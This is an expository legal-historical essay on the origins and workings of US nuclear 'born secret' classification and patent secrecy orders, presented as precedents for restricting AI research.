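# Nuclear and invention secrecy in the United States since the 1940s, and their value as precedents for restricting AI research

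## Where the two secrecy systems came from

Two American laws let the federal government impose secrecy on science or engineering that a private person developed without government help. The Atomic Energy Act covers information about nuclear weapons and nuclear materials, and the Invention Secrecy Act covers inventions in patent applications. Both grew out of the Second World War and remain in force. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026), a law review article by Lily Nestor, found an average of 6,115 patent secrecy orders in effect each year over a recent five-year period. The two laws are the main American precedents for proposals to classify or restrict AI research.

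### Ordinary classification and the two exceptions

Most official secrets in the United States are classified under an executive order, a directive that the president issues without a vote of Congress. The order allows certain officials to mark information top secret, secret or confidential if they judge that its release could damage national security. Information is not classified until one of them does so, as Arvin Quist notes in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter of a history of American classification. This system, ordinary classification, applies to information that the government owns or controls.

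*The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, examined President Carter's 1978 classification order. Under that order, officials could not classify the product of non-government research that drew on no classified material unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. Later presidents' orders have followed the same general plan. Carter's order also named two exceptions, recognising the Atomic Energy Act as a separate basis for classifying information and leaving the Invention Secrecy Act untouched.

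Under the Atomic Energy Act, information on the design and production of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material, and the use of that material for energy is called Restricted Data. It is automatically secret unless the government declassifies it. The government has interpreted the Act to mean that this information is secret from the moment it is created, no matter who creates it, an interpretation known as "born secret".

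A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights to an invention for a term of years in return for describing it publicly. Under the Invention Secrecy Act, the government can issue a secrecy order, which withholds the patent and forbids the applicant to disclose the invention. Most secrecy orders cover inventions by government employees and contractors. Military reviewers called outside inventors "John Does", and a secrecy order on an outside inventor's application, in which the government has no property interest, is called a John Doe order. Lifting a secrecy order is called rescission.

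### Patent secrecy in two world wars

In October 1917, six months after the United States entered the First World War, Congress gave the Commissioner of Patents the power to keep an invention secret if publication might help the enemy or endanger the war effort. A patent contains enough detail for a skilled reader to build the invention, and Congress wanted to keep that information from Germany. The Commissioner could use this power only during wartime, and no secrecy order could outlast the war. An inventor who published anyway, or who applied for a foreign patent without permission, risked losing the American patent, but the law set no fine or prison term. An inventor who obeyed could offer the invention to the government and, once the patent was granted, sue for payment for its use.

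The power to keep inventions secret lapsed when the First World War officially ended, according to the Army cryptologist William Friedman's *Report on Legislation Controlling Patents Important in the National Defense* (1948). Congress revived it on 1 July 1940, while the United States was still neutral in the Second World War, by rewriting the 1917 law (U.S. Congress, 1940). The new version also applied in peacetime, and it let the Commissioner of Patents keep an invention secret for as long as he thought the national interest required. The law was to expire after two years.

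An unsigned paper of February 1941 in the military's patent files, which the House Committee on Government Operations later went through, listed ways around the revived law. An inventor could file abroad, send a description abroad, or publish at home before any secrecy order arrived. That August Congress closed the foreign route by requiring a licence to file a patent application in another country. It also made knowingly breaching a secrecy order a crime, with a fine of up to $10,000 or two years in prison. Two weeks before the law was due to expire, the U.S. Congress (1942) replaced its two-year limit, keeping the law in force for as long as the United States was at war.

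The Commissioner had the legal power to issue secrecy orders, but the armed forces made most of the decisions about which inventions to keep secret. The Army and Navy Patent Advisory Board, which the two services set up in August 1940, had more than 300 technical staff reading applications by the end of the war. If the staff doubted whether an invention had a military use, the Patent Office issued an order to be safe. The number of orders in effect rose from 727 in mid-December 1941 to 8,293 at the end of 1944, on subjects from torpedoes to petroleum, synthetic rubber and nylon. Radar got the strictest treatment. After Roosevelt approved a blackout on the subject in July 1943, the board drafted a letter asking to see every application that mentioned the word, including ones it had already passed over or released.

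### The atomic bomb and the Act of 1946

Scientists tried to keep nuclear research secret before the government wanted to. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, showed that neutrons split the uranium nucleus, and physicists elsewhere soon saw that a bomb might be possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee at Columbia University, began asking colleagues in February 1939 to hold back their results. This failed that year, partly because Frédéric Joliot's group in France did not join. In April 1940 Szilard and others raised the matter with the government's Advisory Committee on Uranium, but it had no interest in controls, and an admiral at the meeting suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

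By June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist and member of the National Academy of Sciences, had a committee reading papers on fission before publication. Sensitive papers went to a short list of researchers and would be published later under their original dates, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery. One unpublished paper contained a measurement showing that graphite would work well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists got their own measurement wrong, dropped graphite and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently with the American figure, though this is speculation.

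The Army took over the bomb project in June 1942 and ran it as the Manhattan Project. Its commander, General Leslie Groves, limited each person to the information their job required. Civilian science administrators had adopted this rule in 1940, largely to convince the military that professors could keep a secret. The project extended military secrecy to employees of private companies and universities on a scale unprecedented in the United States. Quist argues that this experience made peacetime controls seem less strange to scientists than they would have before the war.

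When it appeared in late 1945 that the War Department meant to continue its controls in peacetime, Enrico Fermi and other prominent physicists spoke out against restrictions on basic research. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, of December 1945, leaned toward their position. It provided for the free circulation of basic scientific results and let a new commission restrict only "related technical information", within the limits of the Espionage Act of 1917. Richard Hewlett, a historian of the Atomic Energy Commission, traced the bill's history in a study that the House Committee on Government Operations printed as an appendix.

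Over nearly four months of hearings and closed sessions, the bill shifted from spreading atomic information to controlling it. In January and February 1946, news broke of Soviet spying on atomic work in the United States and Canada. Secretary of War Robert Patterson told McMahon's committee that the Espionage Act was too weak. He testified that it did not clearly forbid people to pass on military information by word of mouth or private letter unless the government could prove subversive intent, and that it did not cover information of military value that private persons discovered themselves. The senators also could not draw a workable line between basic science and technique. They dropped the distinction, changed the section's title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information", and created the category of Restricted Data.

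The new definition began with the words "all data" and excluded only what the Commission decided it could safely publish. This was a smaller step for the committee than it now appears, because nearly everything known about the subject was already a wartime secret held by the government. Hewlett reads the definition as recognizing that the information was already classified and would remain so unless the government acted to release it. He calls the definition the seed of the born-secret idea. It is less clear whether the senators also meant to cover a physicist working alone years later, though Patterson had raised private discovery with them before they chose the wording.

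In the House, conservatives who thought the bill would give the bomb to the Soviet Union proposed to require a unanimous vote of the planned Atomic Energy Commission for any release of information, and to return the atomic program to the military for five years. Most of their amendments failed, usually by small margins, and one motion to send the bill back to committee failed by nine votes. The bill became law on 1 August 1946. The Act set up the Commission as a civilian body of five members and gave the government a monopoly over fissionable material. It put no time limit on the secrecy and did not tie it to the war or any other emergency.

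### How patent secrecy became permanent

The Patent Office, meanwhile, had been ending its own wartime secrecy. On 30 August 1945, two weeks after Japan's surrender, the Commissioner of Patents met the defence agencies, and all agreed that he should lift the secrecy orders all at once after 90 days, except for inventions that an agency had asked to keep secret. Secrecy would therefore end by default, whereas Congress would later make atomic information secret by default. The Secretary of Commerce said that some 12,000 orders had been issued during the war and about 8,000 were still in force, most of them covering inventions with commercial uses.

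The general rescission of secrecy orders took effect on 30 November 1945. It lifted 6,575 orders, and 799 were left at the end of the year. The War Production Board, which had sponsored hundreds of orders, asked to keep only those on a jet-type motor and a uranium power generator. One Patent Office official expected that atomic bomb developments might soon be the only secret cases. The number of orders in force rose again to 1,140 within eleven months, and to 3,435 by the end of July 1951.

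The Patent Office could still issue secrecy orders because the United States had not made peace with Germany or Japan, so the war was not legally over and the 1942 law remained in force. Friedman warned in April 1948 that control over private patents on codes and ciphers would lapse on the day the war officially ended. The only permanent rule covered applications that the government owned, whose processing it could suspend for three years at a time. Contractors sometimes signed their inventions over to the government under an agreement to get them back later, which the Navy's patent counsel described to Congress as "a legal shenanigan". Friedman preferred a general law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, which did not distinguish between government and private inventors.

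At first, Congress did not pass bills to make patent secrecy permanent, such as the Senate's *S. 1726* (1947). On 23 September 1949, Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Within three weeks, the military's patent board described the legislation in a memorandum as an "Urgent" priority of the Defense Department. The board also worried there that opponents might tell Congress about apparent abuses, such as American applications that were still under secrecy orders after foreign governments had published the matching patents.

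The House held a 65-minute hearing in May 1950, with the Navy's patent counsel as its only witness. The Korean War began the next month, and on 16 December 1950 Truman proclaimed a national emergency. Marx Leva, an assistant secretary of defence, sent the department's new draft bill to the Bureau of the Budget, along with a letter for Congress warning that there would be almost unrestricted access to patented scientific and technical advances once the temporary law expired.

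At the second House hearing, in August 1951, nobody opposed the bill in principle, and the argument was about how long a secrecy order should last. M. O. Hayes, patent counsel for the Office of Naval Research, wanted to drop the requirement to renew each order every year. He testified that the wartime board had tried annual review and failed, because 3,000 orders meant ten cases a day for engineers who had other work. Paul Rose, for the American Patent Law Association, called peacetime secrecy "a drastic thing" and argued for a definite limit. Representative Edwin Willis of Louisiana supported the bill but worried about its reach, because the wartime orders had covered even ship paint.

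Congress kept the yearly renewal rule but suspended it for orders in force during a war or a national emergency. Truman's national emergency was already under way, so the rule did not affect those orders until 1979. The bill was urgent because a peace treaty with Japan was about to end the legal state of war. Patrick McCarran, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, told the Senate that the temporary laws would "soon become of no force and effect". The House passed the bill without debate and the Senate without a recorded vote, and Truman signed it on 1 February 1952. The state of war ended on 28 April, according to notes to the U.S. Code that CustomsMobile, a customs reference site, reproduces.

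The *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* took effect in 1952. It kept existing secrecy orders in force, gave inventors a right of appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, and let them claim compensation for damage caused by an order, even if the government never used the invention. It did not change the Atomic Energy Act. The House Judiciary Committee's main reason for extending secrecy into peacetime was that people develop militarily useful inventions when the country is at peace. In 1980, the House Committee on Government Operations concluded that Congress had never stated a rationale for peacetime secrecy. That is a little harsh, but the reason Congress did give sets no clear limit on such secrecy, and the members who voted for the act were thinking mostly about a deadline.

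### The Atomic Energy Act of 1954

By 1953 companies that wanted to develop power reactors were pressing for access to the technology, and the Eisenhower administration supported them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced the 1946 law and opened nuclear power to private industry. Companies could see Restricted Data in specified fields, mostly reactor technology, if they accepted the Commission's security rules.

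The secrecy rules stayed almost the same. The main addition was a power to move information out of Restricted Data into another category, which officials later named Formerly Restricted Data. This category covers information that mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, and despite its name, the information is still classified.

Congress also left unresolved a known doubt about whether the law covered private work on atomic energy. In 1947 the Attorney General had advised the Commission that the 1946 Act probably did, but that Congress could remove any uncertainty by adding a few words, such as "whatever the source of origin". The Commission passed his letter to the congressional committee in charge, but the definition in the 1954 Act does not contain those words.

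## How nuclear information becomes secret without a decision

The 1954 Act defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes data that officials have released or moved into another category. The definition depends only on subject, so it covers even data whose release would do little harm. The Department of Energy took over the Atomic Energy Commission's secrecy powers in 1977, and its *Restricted Data*, a short official definition, replaces "data" with "information".

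### The definition

Quist compares the 1946 and 1954 definitions of Restricted Data and finds little difference. The 1954 Act added weapon design to weapon manufacture and use, and replaced "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material" so that the category could cover fusion fuels such as tritium. The test for releasing information changed more. Under the 1946 Act, the Commission could release information only if publication would not adversely affect the country's defence and security. Since 1954 the test has been whether publication would cause "undue risk", which allows officials to accept some risk.

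Congress also defined some of the Act's terms broadly. "Design" includes research data, and "research and development" includes "theoretical analysis, exploration, or experimentation", so a calculation on paper can be Restricted Data. Mary Cheh, a law professor at George Washington University who studied the Act in 1980, thought the definition of Restricted Data could conceivably cover a discussion in a college physics class or daily news reports on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

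Unlike Restricted Data, ordinary information stays unclassified until an official acts. Carter's 1978 order also required the information to belong to one of several listed kinds, and the secrecy lasted six years, or in some cases up to twenty (thirty for information from foreign governments). The secrecy of Restricted Data has no end date. An early House version of the 1954 bill would have ended it after three years unless officials found that security still required it, but Congress dropped the clause.

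### Classification guides and the 1998 regulations

People who work with nuclear information still need to know what is secret, so they use classification guides. A guide lists the topics in a field and shows whether each is unclassified or classified, and at what level. The Act has no levels, but the department borrowed the three used in ordinary classification. To review a document, a reviewer looks up the facts it contains in the guide.

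The guides record which parts of the field officials have released and how closely to protect the rest, which would be secret even without a guide. In a 1980 letter to Congress, Eric Fygi, the department's deputy general counsel, explained that only officials ranked assistant secretary or higher could make the original decision to declassify information. Officials further down applied that decision to particular documents, which he described as largely technical and scientific work. The U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* requires continuous review of the guides and the secret information itself.

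Once officials release a topic, new work on it should no longer be automatically secret. K. E. Fields, the Commission's general manager, told Congress in 1956 that information developed later in a released area was not "born" classified. The department's 1998 regulations, however, allow officials to treat new information in a released area as Restricted Data if it has not spread widely in public.

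Outsiders have had trouble finding out which information is secret. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, complained to Congress in 1957 that nobody outside the Commission's declassification division knew for certain what was still secret. In 1979 the only list of released information that Cheh could obtain was more than six years old, and the department called it obsolete.

The 1998 regulations were the first to set out the rules for classifying and declassifying nuclear information. They list 14 subject areas in which officials presume that information is unclassified and six in which they presume it is classified. Under the regulations, information that a private person generates becomes classified as Restricted Data only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy decides so in writing, and neither can delegate the decision.

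This rule brings private work much closer to ordinary classification, because a named official has to decide. It also fits awkwardly with the Act. Quist objects to the word "classify" elsewhere in the regulations because the Act only lets officials judge whether information meets the definition, and then release it or not. The department could repeal the rule without going back to Congress.

### Offences, injunctions and patents

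The main offence is communicating Restricted Data, and it applies to anyone who has the data, "lawfully or unlawfully". The penalty depends on the person's state of mind. Someone who intends to injure the United States, or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation, faces up to life imprisonment. The 1954 Act also allowed the death penalty if the jury recommended it, but Congress had removed this by 1980. Someone who only has "reason to believe" that the data will be used in either way faces up to ten years in prison. In 1980 the maximum fine was $20,000 with intent and $10,000 with reason to believe, and Congress has since raised both.

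The scope of "reason to believe" is unclear. When Cheh wrote, no appeal court had interpreted the phrase in the Atomic Energy Act, but the Supreme Court had read similar words in the Espionage Act broadly in *Gorin v. United States* (1941). An advantage to a foreign nation was enough, even if the United States suffered no harm. On that reading, a scientist who publishes a discovery to help American research could commit the offence if he knows that other countries will also benefit.

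Present and former government employees, contractors and licensees commit a lesser offence if they knowingly give Restricted Data to someone who has no authority to receive it. Prosecutors do not have to prove anything about harm or foreign advantage, and in 1980 the maximum penalty was a $2,500 fine. The Act has separate offences for acquiring or altering Restricted Data with intent to harm the United States or help a foreign nation.

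The government can also act before anyone discloses anything. If the department judges that a person is about to break the secrecy provisions, the Attorney General can ask a federal court for an injunction. In 1979 the government used this power against *The Progressive*, a small monthly magazine that planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Cheh noticed a circular argument in the government's case, that the editors had reason to believe publication would cause harm because the government had told them so.

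Patent law reinforces the secrecy. Nobody can patent an invention that is useful only in atomic weapons, and the Act cancelled existing patents of this kind, with compensation. Inventors can patent an invention that also has other uses, but they have no rights over its use in weapons. The physicist Keith Brueckner applied in 1970 to patent fuel pellets for controlled fusion. Officials treated his application as Restricted Data until 1974, and the Patent Office then refused it because it considered the pellets useful only in a weapon. The Department of Energy sided with Brueckner, and an appeal court reversed the refusal in 1980 because the pellets had civilian uses.

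The ban also applies to the government's own inventions. In 1979 officials opened 25 Manhattan Project patent applications that had been sealed for nearly 35 years. The department found that all 25 still contained Restricted Data and abandoned the applications because the inventions were unpatentable.

Another provision requires anyone who makes an invention or discovery useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy to apply for a patent or send the department a complete description within six months. The department sees the invention either way, because the Patent Office must forward applications in the field to it.

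### Did Congress mean to cover private work?

Hewlett found that Atomic Energy Commission officials almost never used the phrase "born classified" but relied on the idea from the agency's creation in 1946 to its abolition in 1975. They relied on it even for information that arose "in the mind of a private citizen working in his own home".

In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission did not have to test its claim that Restricted Data included privately developed information, because the companies that worked with Restricted Data had accepted the Commission's rules by contract or permit. Its staff first spelled out the claim for the commissioners in July 1964, in a draft regulation called Part 26. They wrote that the definition included information generated by any person, even someone who had never taken part in government atomic work. Under the draft, people would have needed a permit to share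 Restricted Data they had developed themselves.

The Commission consulted the Department of Justice, where Wayne Barrett of the Office of Legal Counsel had doubts. Controlling private information would have been a drastic step, he thought, and Congress would have mentioned it where it gave its reasons for the Act's other controls. He went through the sections that the Commission relied on:

- The section on controlling the spread of Restricted Data stated a policy and did not grant a power.
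- The rules on security clearances applied to contractors and licensees, which implied that the Commission had no such control over anyone else.
- The power to make rules protecting Restricted Data covered data that people received through activities authorised under the Act, and a private discoverer has not received anything.
- The criminal sections dealt with treasonable conduct and conspiracies, so they were doubtful authority for a system of permits.

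Franklin Parks, the Commission's lawyer on the subject, admitted that these arguments had "substantial merit". He relied mostly on history in his answer, arguing that Congress had wanted above all to protect the secret of the bomb in 1946 and that the sections should be read together in that light. He based the regulation on the Commission's general power to make rules for carrying out the Act, a power that carried no criminal penalties. Hewlett concluded that Parks did not strictly refute Barrett but made the legal authority look better. In 1966 the Justice Department accepted the regulation on condition that the Commission remove specific references to criminal punishment.

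When the Commission published the proposal in 1967, the New York City Bar Association's atomic energy committee objected that the word "all" was "fragile support" for such a limit on private rights. It also argued that Congress had never clearly faced the question, because important private research began only after the 1954 Act. The second claim seems overstated, since Patterson had told the senators about private discoveries in 1946 and the Attorney General's letter on the same subject reached the joint committee in 1947.

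The committee heard about automatic secrecy again in 1953, when J. G. Beckerly, the Commission's director of classification, testified that information on power reactors was "born" classified. Oscar Ruebhausen, who spoke for a New York bar committee, urged Congress to make most atomic data "born free" and to keep automatic secrecy for narrow categories such as weapons. Members of Congress must therefore have known that the secrecy was automatic when they re-enacted the definition almost unchanged a year later. But Beckerly and Ruebhausen were mainly discussing industry's access to a government monopoly, so their testimony is weaker evidence about whether Congress meant to cover a private person's own ideas.

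Cheh found evidence in the Act's text both for and against treating privately generated information as Restricted Data. The Act has a procedure for removing information about other countries' atomic programmes from the category, which suggests that Restricted Data need not come from the American government. Some of the patent and compensation provisions also seem to assume that a private application can contain it. But the Act's detailed rules on who may have "access" to Restricted Data make little sense for people who thought of the information themselves. Cheh added that courts should not read a law as authorising something of doubtful constitutionality unless Congress clearly said so.

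The government has the better argument on the statute's wording alone, because "all data" is hard to read as "all government data". The legislative history supports its position much less, since members of Congress heard about private discoveries more than once and never settled whether the law covered them.

The Commission revised Part 26 again, but in January 1969 the commissioners were still unsure of its legal basis, and they never issued it. The government still held to its interpretation of the law in 1978, when Donald Kerr, a Department of Energy official, told a Senate committee that if an author's work from public sources turned out to be Restricted Data, "he would have no rights to publish it".

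### Centrifuges, student bomb designs and laser enrichment

The Commission had to confront private research when several American companies wanted to develop gas centrifuges in 1960. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate out uranium-235, an isotope used in bombs. The Commission feared that centrifuges could produce bomb material cheaply in small plants that were easy to hide. But private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent work, and a ban would have put American firms at a disadvantage.

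The staff proposed that companies get access to the Commission's data in return for giving the government their technical results and licenses to their inventions. In June 1960 the staff noticed that a company with no interest in the Commission's data would escape the rules, and by November they wanted to apply the rules to everyone. Several companies questioned this, and the Commission responded by adding a clause stating that the terms applied whether or not a company wanted access to its data. The regulation took effect on 20 April 1961. Hewlett reads it as implying that private centrifuge research would inevitably produce Restricted Data.

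By 1964 the Commission's own contractors were well ahead of the private firms, and the staff concluded that it was prudent to cut off the firms' access to government data. Four companies carried on under "no-funds contracts", in which the government paid nothing and the company accepted government controls. In March 1967 the Commission decided that ending private centrifuge work would best serve national security. According to Quist, it asked the companies to stop and they complied. One of them had no other business. Because none sued, no court ruled on whether the Commission could have forced them to stop.

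A similar problem came up in late 1969, when KMS Industries, a Michigan company, consulted the Commission about using lasers to heat small pellets of fuel until they underwent fusion. The work had possible uses in designing hydrogen bombs, so the Commission considered the information the company was producing to be born secret. Part 26 might have covered the case, but the Commission had never issued it and went back to negotiating contracts.

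In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, used published sources to write a paper on how to design a plutonium bomb. Popular accounts say that the FBI confiscated it. Even if it did, that would not show that any official had judged the design to be Restricted Data. The government did not prosecute Phillips, and he later published a book about the episode.

In May 1978 Dmitri Rotow, a Harvard student, found a report on the design of a nuclear weapon in the public library at Los Alamos, the New Mexico town with the weapons laboratory. He wrote a paper on its contents, and the Department of Energy classified his paper. Representative Paul McCloskey, who described the case to Congress, listed several other people whose writing the department had classified, although they believed they had used published information.

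The 2001 decision on laser enrichment followed a more orderly procedure. An Australian company had developed SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), a process for enriching uranium. On 26 June 2001 the Secretary of Energy determined that certain privately generated information about the process was Restricted Data. Quist identifies this as the first use of the 1998 rule on private work.

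Research on new methods of isotope separation had already been a partial exception to automatic secrecy. Under notices from 1967 and 1972, researchers could work openly on methods other than gaseous diffusion and centrifuges until a method showed a "reasonable potential" for separating useful quantities of special nuclear material. Quist remarks that this information becomes classified only when it reaches "adolescence". The exception makes practical sense because most new methods fail, and secrecy from the first experiment would burden a lot of harmless research. But it requires officials to judge when a method has become promising, the kind of decision the born-secret reading was supposed to make unnecessary.

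### A notebook at home

Suppose a physicist who has never worked for the government or held a security clearance works out at home how to make a fission bomb smaller, and writes the result in a notebook. If the Department of Energy has already declassified that topic, the notebook has the same legal status as any other. But the physicist may not be able to find out whether the topic has been declassified, because some classification guides are themselves classified. In 1980, the department's rules also barred government weapons experts from publicly confirming or denying the accuracy of articles on weapon design.

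On the born-secret reading of the Act, the physicist's result is Restricted Data even before the physicist writes it down, if the department has not released the topic. Under the 1998 regulations, the result is not yet classified, because neither the Secretary nor the Deputy Secretary has made a written decision about it. The two positions are hard to reconcile unless one reads the regulations as a promise about when the department will enforce the Act.

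The physicist can probably keep the notebook. Department of Energy witnesses told a House subcommittee in 1980 that no statute prohibits the mere possession of Restricted Data. Quist suggests that a person who creates such information could be barred from possessing it for lack of a clearance, but he does not identify an offence that this person would commit. However, the duty to report useful discoveries within six months may well apply, and the report would go to the officials who decide whether the result is secret.

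Telling a colleague is riskier. The lesser offence, which requires only a knowing disclosure, does not apply to this physicist, though it would apply to someone who had once worked at a weapons laboratory. For the main offence, prosecutors would have to prove that the physicist intended to harm the United States or help a foreign nation, or had reason to believe the information would be used to do so. That would be hard to prove after a private conversation with an American colleague, but easier if the colleague worked on another country's weapons or the physicist posted the result online. McCloskey, a former prosecutor, wrote in 1980 that the Justice Department and the FBI had little hope of convicting private citizens under the Act, and he agreed.

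If the department learns of the result before it spreads, officials can write to the physicist and explain that disclosure would help other countries build weapons. After that letter, it is much harder for the physicist to claim to have had no reason to believe this, and the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction.

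## How a patent application becomes a secret

In December 1939 David Pelton Moore, an inventor and patent attorney, drew up a patent application for an explosive that used rubber as a binder. He had it notarised but did not file it. For more than fifteen years he tried to sell the explosive, and no secrecy order restricted him, because the government can issue one only on a patent application. He gave a railway testing bureau a sample and the Navy 20 pounds to test, and approached Firestone and other large companies. He filed in July 1955, when the United Mine Workers were interested in financing production. The following March he received a secrecy order, which forbade him to describe the invention to anyone who did not already know about it. In 1980 Moore, then about 102 years old, told a House Government Operations subcommittee that the order had ended the union's interest.

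The Invention Secrecy Act has changed little since then, and an application filed today goes through much the same steps.

### Screening

The Patent Office, now the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), has a small unit of examiners with security clearances who check incoming applications. In 1980 the unit had about 30 professionals and 20 clerks, and colleagues called it "the secret group". Robert Stoll, a former Commissioner of Patents, said in a court declaration quoted in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) that only a few dozen of the roughly 10,000 people in the Commissioner's office work on the Act.

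The examiners look for inventions that a defence agency might want kept secret but in which the government has no property interest. They do not screen the government's own applications, because each agency reviews its own and asks for a secrecy order if it wants one. They also do not normally refer inventions made abroad, although anything concerning atomic energy goes to the Department of Energy wherever it came from, according to *Administration of the Invention Secrecy Act in the Patent and Trademark Office* (1991).

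Their main guide is the Patent Security Category Review List, written by the Armed Services Patent Advisory Board, the successor to the wartime Army and Navy board. The list is classified, but the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that campaigns against excessive secrecy, obtained the January 1971 edition under the Freedom of Information Act. That edition has 21 groups of technology, each divided into narrower topics. Nestor found chemical warfare agents on it, but also solar photovoltaic generators, inflatable boats and rafts, and noise devices for psychological warfare. One entry covers weapons systems using "any component or components that would bring about a unique result or results", which could describe almost any new weapon.

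The 1971 edition was still in use twenty years later, with five pages of revisions. The government released a 2009 edition with nearly everything blacked out except the headings of the broad groups, which match those of 1971. Nestor compares this with a similar 2008 list that the British government released almost complete, and doubts that the American redactions are necessary. Her comparison assumes that the two lists cover similar technology, which is likely between close allies, but outsiders cannot check it.

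Few patent applications receive secrecy orders. In fiscal 1979 the Patent Office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 of them to defence agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of these orders, 200 were on applications that already had classification markings when they arrived, and the other 43 were on inventions that nobody had yet marked as secret.

New secrecy orders rose from roughly 50 a year in fiscal 2020 and 2021 to 356 in fiscal 2024, according to Patent Office data in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. IPWatchdog's figure of about 50 orders a year from 600,000 applications is therefore out of date.

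The security review has to be quick because the Patent Office may publish an application still under review once six months have passed since filing and three months since the referral. It normally publishes applications 18 months after filing. *Secrecy, Access, National Security, and Foreign Filing*, a chapter of the USPTO's manual for examiners, reproduces a rule that forbids publication if it would harm national security.

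### The agency's opinion

An application that matches the list goes to each interested agency. The Patent Advisory Board handles applications for the armed forces and picks technical experts to read them. The experts must sign a dated record that they have seen the application, and they may use what they learn only to decide on secrecy.

Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, the legal test depends on who owns the invention. If the government has a property interest, the agency's head need only believe that publication "might" be detrimental to the national security. For a private invention, the Patent Office refers the application if publication "might" be detrimental, but the agency head must then believe that it "would be detrimental to the national security".

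The difference between "might" and "would" gives private inventors less protection than it seems to, because both tests depend on the agency head's opinion. The statute does not define detriment or require the agency to explain its opinion to the inventor. The House Committee on Government Operations called this basis for secrecy "subjective and absolute", and compared it unfavourably with President Carter's order on ordinary classification, which required officials to find that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage. In practice the agency head rarely forms the opinion. The chairman of the Patent Advisory Board testified in 1980 that the Defense Department had delegated this task down through the military services to his board.

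Once an agency asks for a secrecy order, the Commissioner of Patents "shall" issue it. If the invention is already public, the Patent Office can try to persuade the agency to withdraw the request, but it cannot refuse. In 1980 the committee recommended that Congress consider giving the Commissioner the power to refuse, but the wording has not changed.

An agency can also ask the Commissioner to seal an application so that even examiners with clearances cannot read it. Two applications, both sponsored by the Air Force, were under seal in 1980.

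The inventor learns of this process when the secrecy order arrives. Until April 1980, the standard form did not name the agency that had requested the order, and Moore never found out who had requested his.

### Three types of order

The Patent Office has three types of secrecy order, and they differ a great deal in what the inventor may still do. USPTO's *Secrecy Orders*, another part of the manual, describes them:

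- A Type I order covers unclassified technology with military or space uses that is subject to export controls.
- A Type II order covers classified or classifiable information when the owner of the application has a security agreement with the Defense Department.
- A Type III order covers everything else that an agency considers detrimental to publish, including orders from agencies outside the Defense Department.

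A Type I order is fairly mild. The inventor can make and sell the product in the United States, sell it abroad with an export licence, and discuss it for what the rules call legitimate business purposes. The order also names the countries where the inventor may seek a patent, all of which have secrecy agreements with the United States. The manual lists 18, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. The European Patent Office has no such agreement, so the inventor must apply to individual member countries instead.

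The legal basis for Type I orders on private inventors is weak. The Defense Department adopted the criteria for these orders from a 1983 law on technical data "in the possession of, or under the control of" the department. The 1991 article on administering the Act explains that a private patent application counts as under the department's control because defence agencies have the authority to review it, but authority to review an application is not the same as control over its contents.

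Under a Type II order, the owner handles the invention like any other classified material, which defence contractors already know how to do. However, *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office* (1991), a USPTO account, describes orders that gave a classification level without showing which passages were secret, so the holder had to protect the whole document. Officials sometimes chose Type II because the inventor's lawyer had a security clearance, even though the inventor had none.

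Type III is the strictest. The inventor may not disclose the invention to anyone new without the Commissioner's written consent, although the order often comes with a permit that relaxes this. Type III also matters most to outsiders since, according to the 1991 USPTO account, it exists for information that officials would classify for its technical content if the government had a known property interest in it.

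Every order covers the invention as well as the application. The inventor cannot describe the invention in a journal article or a sales brochure, or disclose it to their own employees unless the order permits it. The order also covers any other application that contains a significant part of the same material. The Patent Office's position in 1980 was that an order continued even if the inventor abandoned the application.

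The order also creates duties concerning people who already know about the invention. If the inventor has told an American in the United States, the inventor must warn that person about the order and the penalties. If the inventor has told a foreigner, the inventor must not mention the order and must send the Patent Office the person's name and address and the date of the conversation.

### The frozen application

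The examiner continues to work on the application while it is secret. If the examiner decides that the invention is patentable, the Patent Office notifies the applicant and suspends the case. In September 1979, 2,604 applications were at this stage. If the examiner rejects the application, the applicant has to appeal to keep it pending, but the appeal is normally on hold until the secrecy order ends. An international application lapses if the order is still in force at the treaty's deadline for forwarding it.

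An order lasts one year, but the agency can renew it any number of times. The inventor can ask for three kinds of relief. A permit allows disclosure to particular people. A modification changes the order's terms, for example to allow a foreign application. A petition to file abroad must list every lawyer and agent who will handle the papers and vouch for their "loyalty and integrity". A rescission ends the order, and inventors usually request one because the information is already public. An inventor can also offer to cut the sensitive passages, if the application still explains the invention without them.

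Few inventors petition to have a secrecy order lifted or relaxed. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (November 2025), the USPTO expected 5 petitions a year for rescission, 20 for disclosure or modification, and 1 for a general permit. At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 orders were in force. The number of petitions is low partly because contractors who know their work is classified have little reason to object. Outside inventors also have reasons not to petition. The USPTO forwards the petition to the defence agency for a decision, and the inventor may have to argue against an opinion without knowing the grounds for it.

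After a refusal, the inventor has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The House deleted from the 1951 bill a requirement that inventors petition before appealing, but the Patent Office later restored it by regulation. Between 1958 and 1980, three appeals reached the Department of Commerce, and in each case the secrecy order ended before the Secretary ruled. Those appeals may have worked by putting pressure on the agency, but they left no ruling for later inventors to cite.

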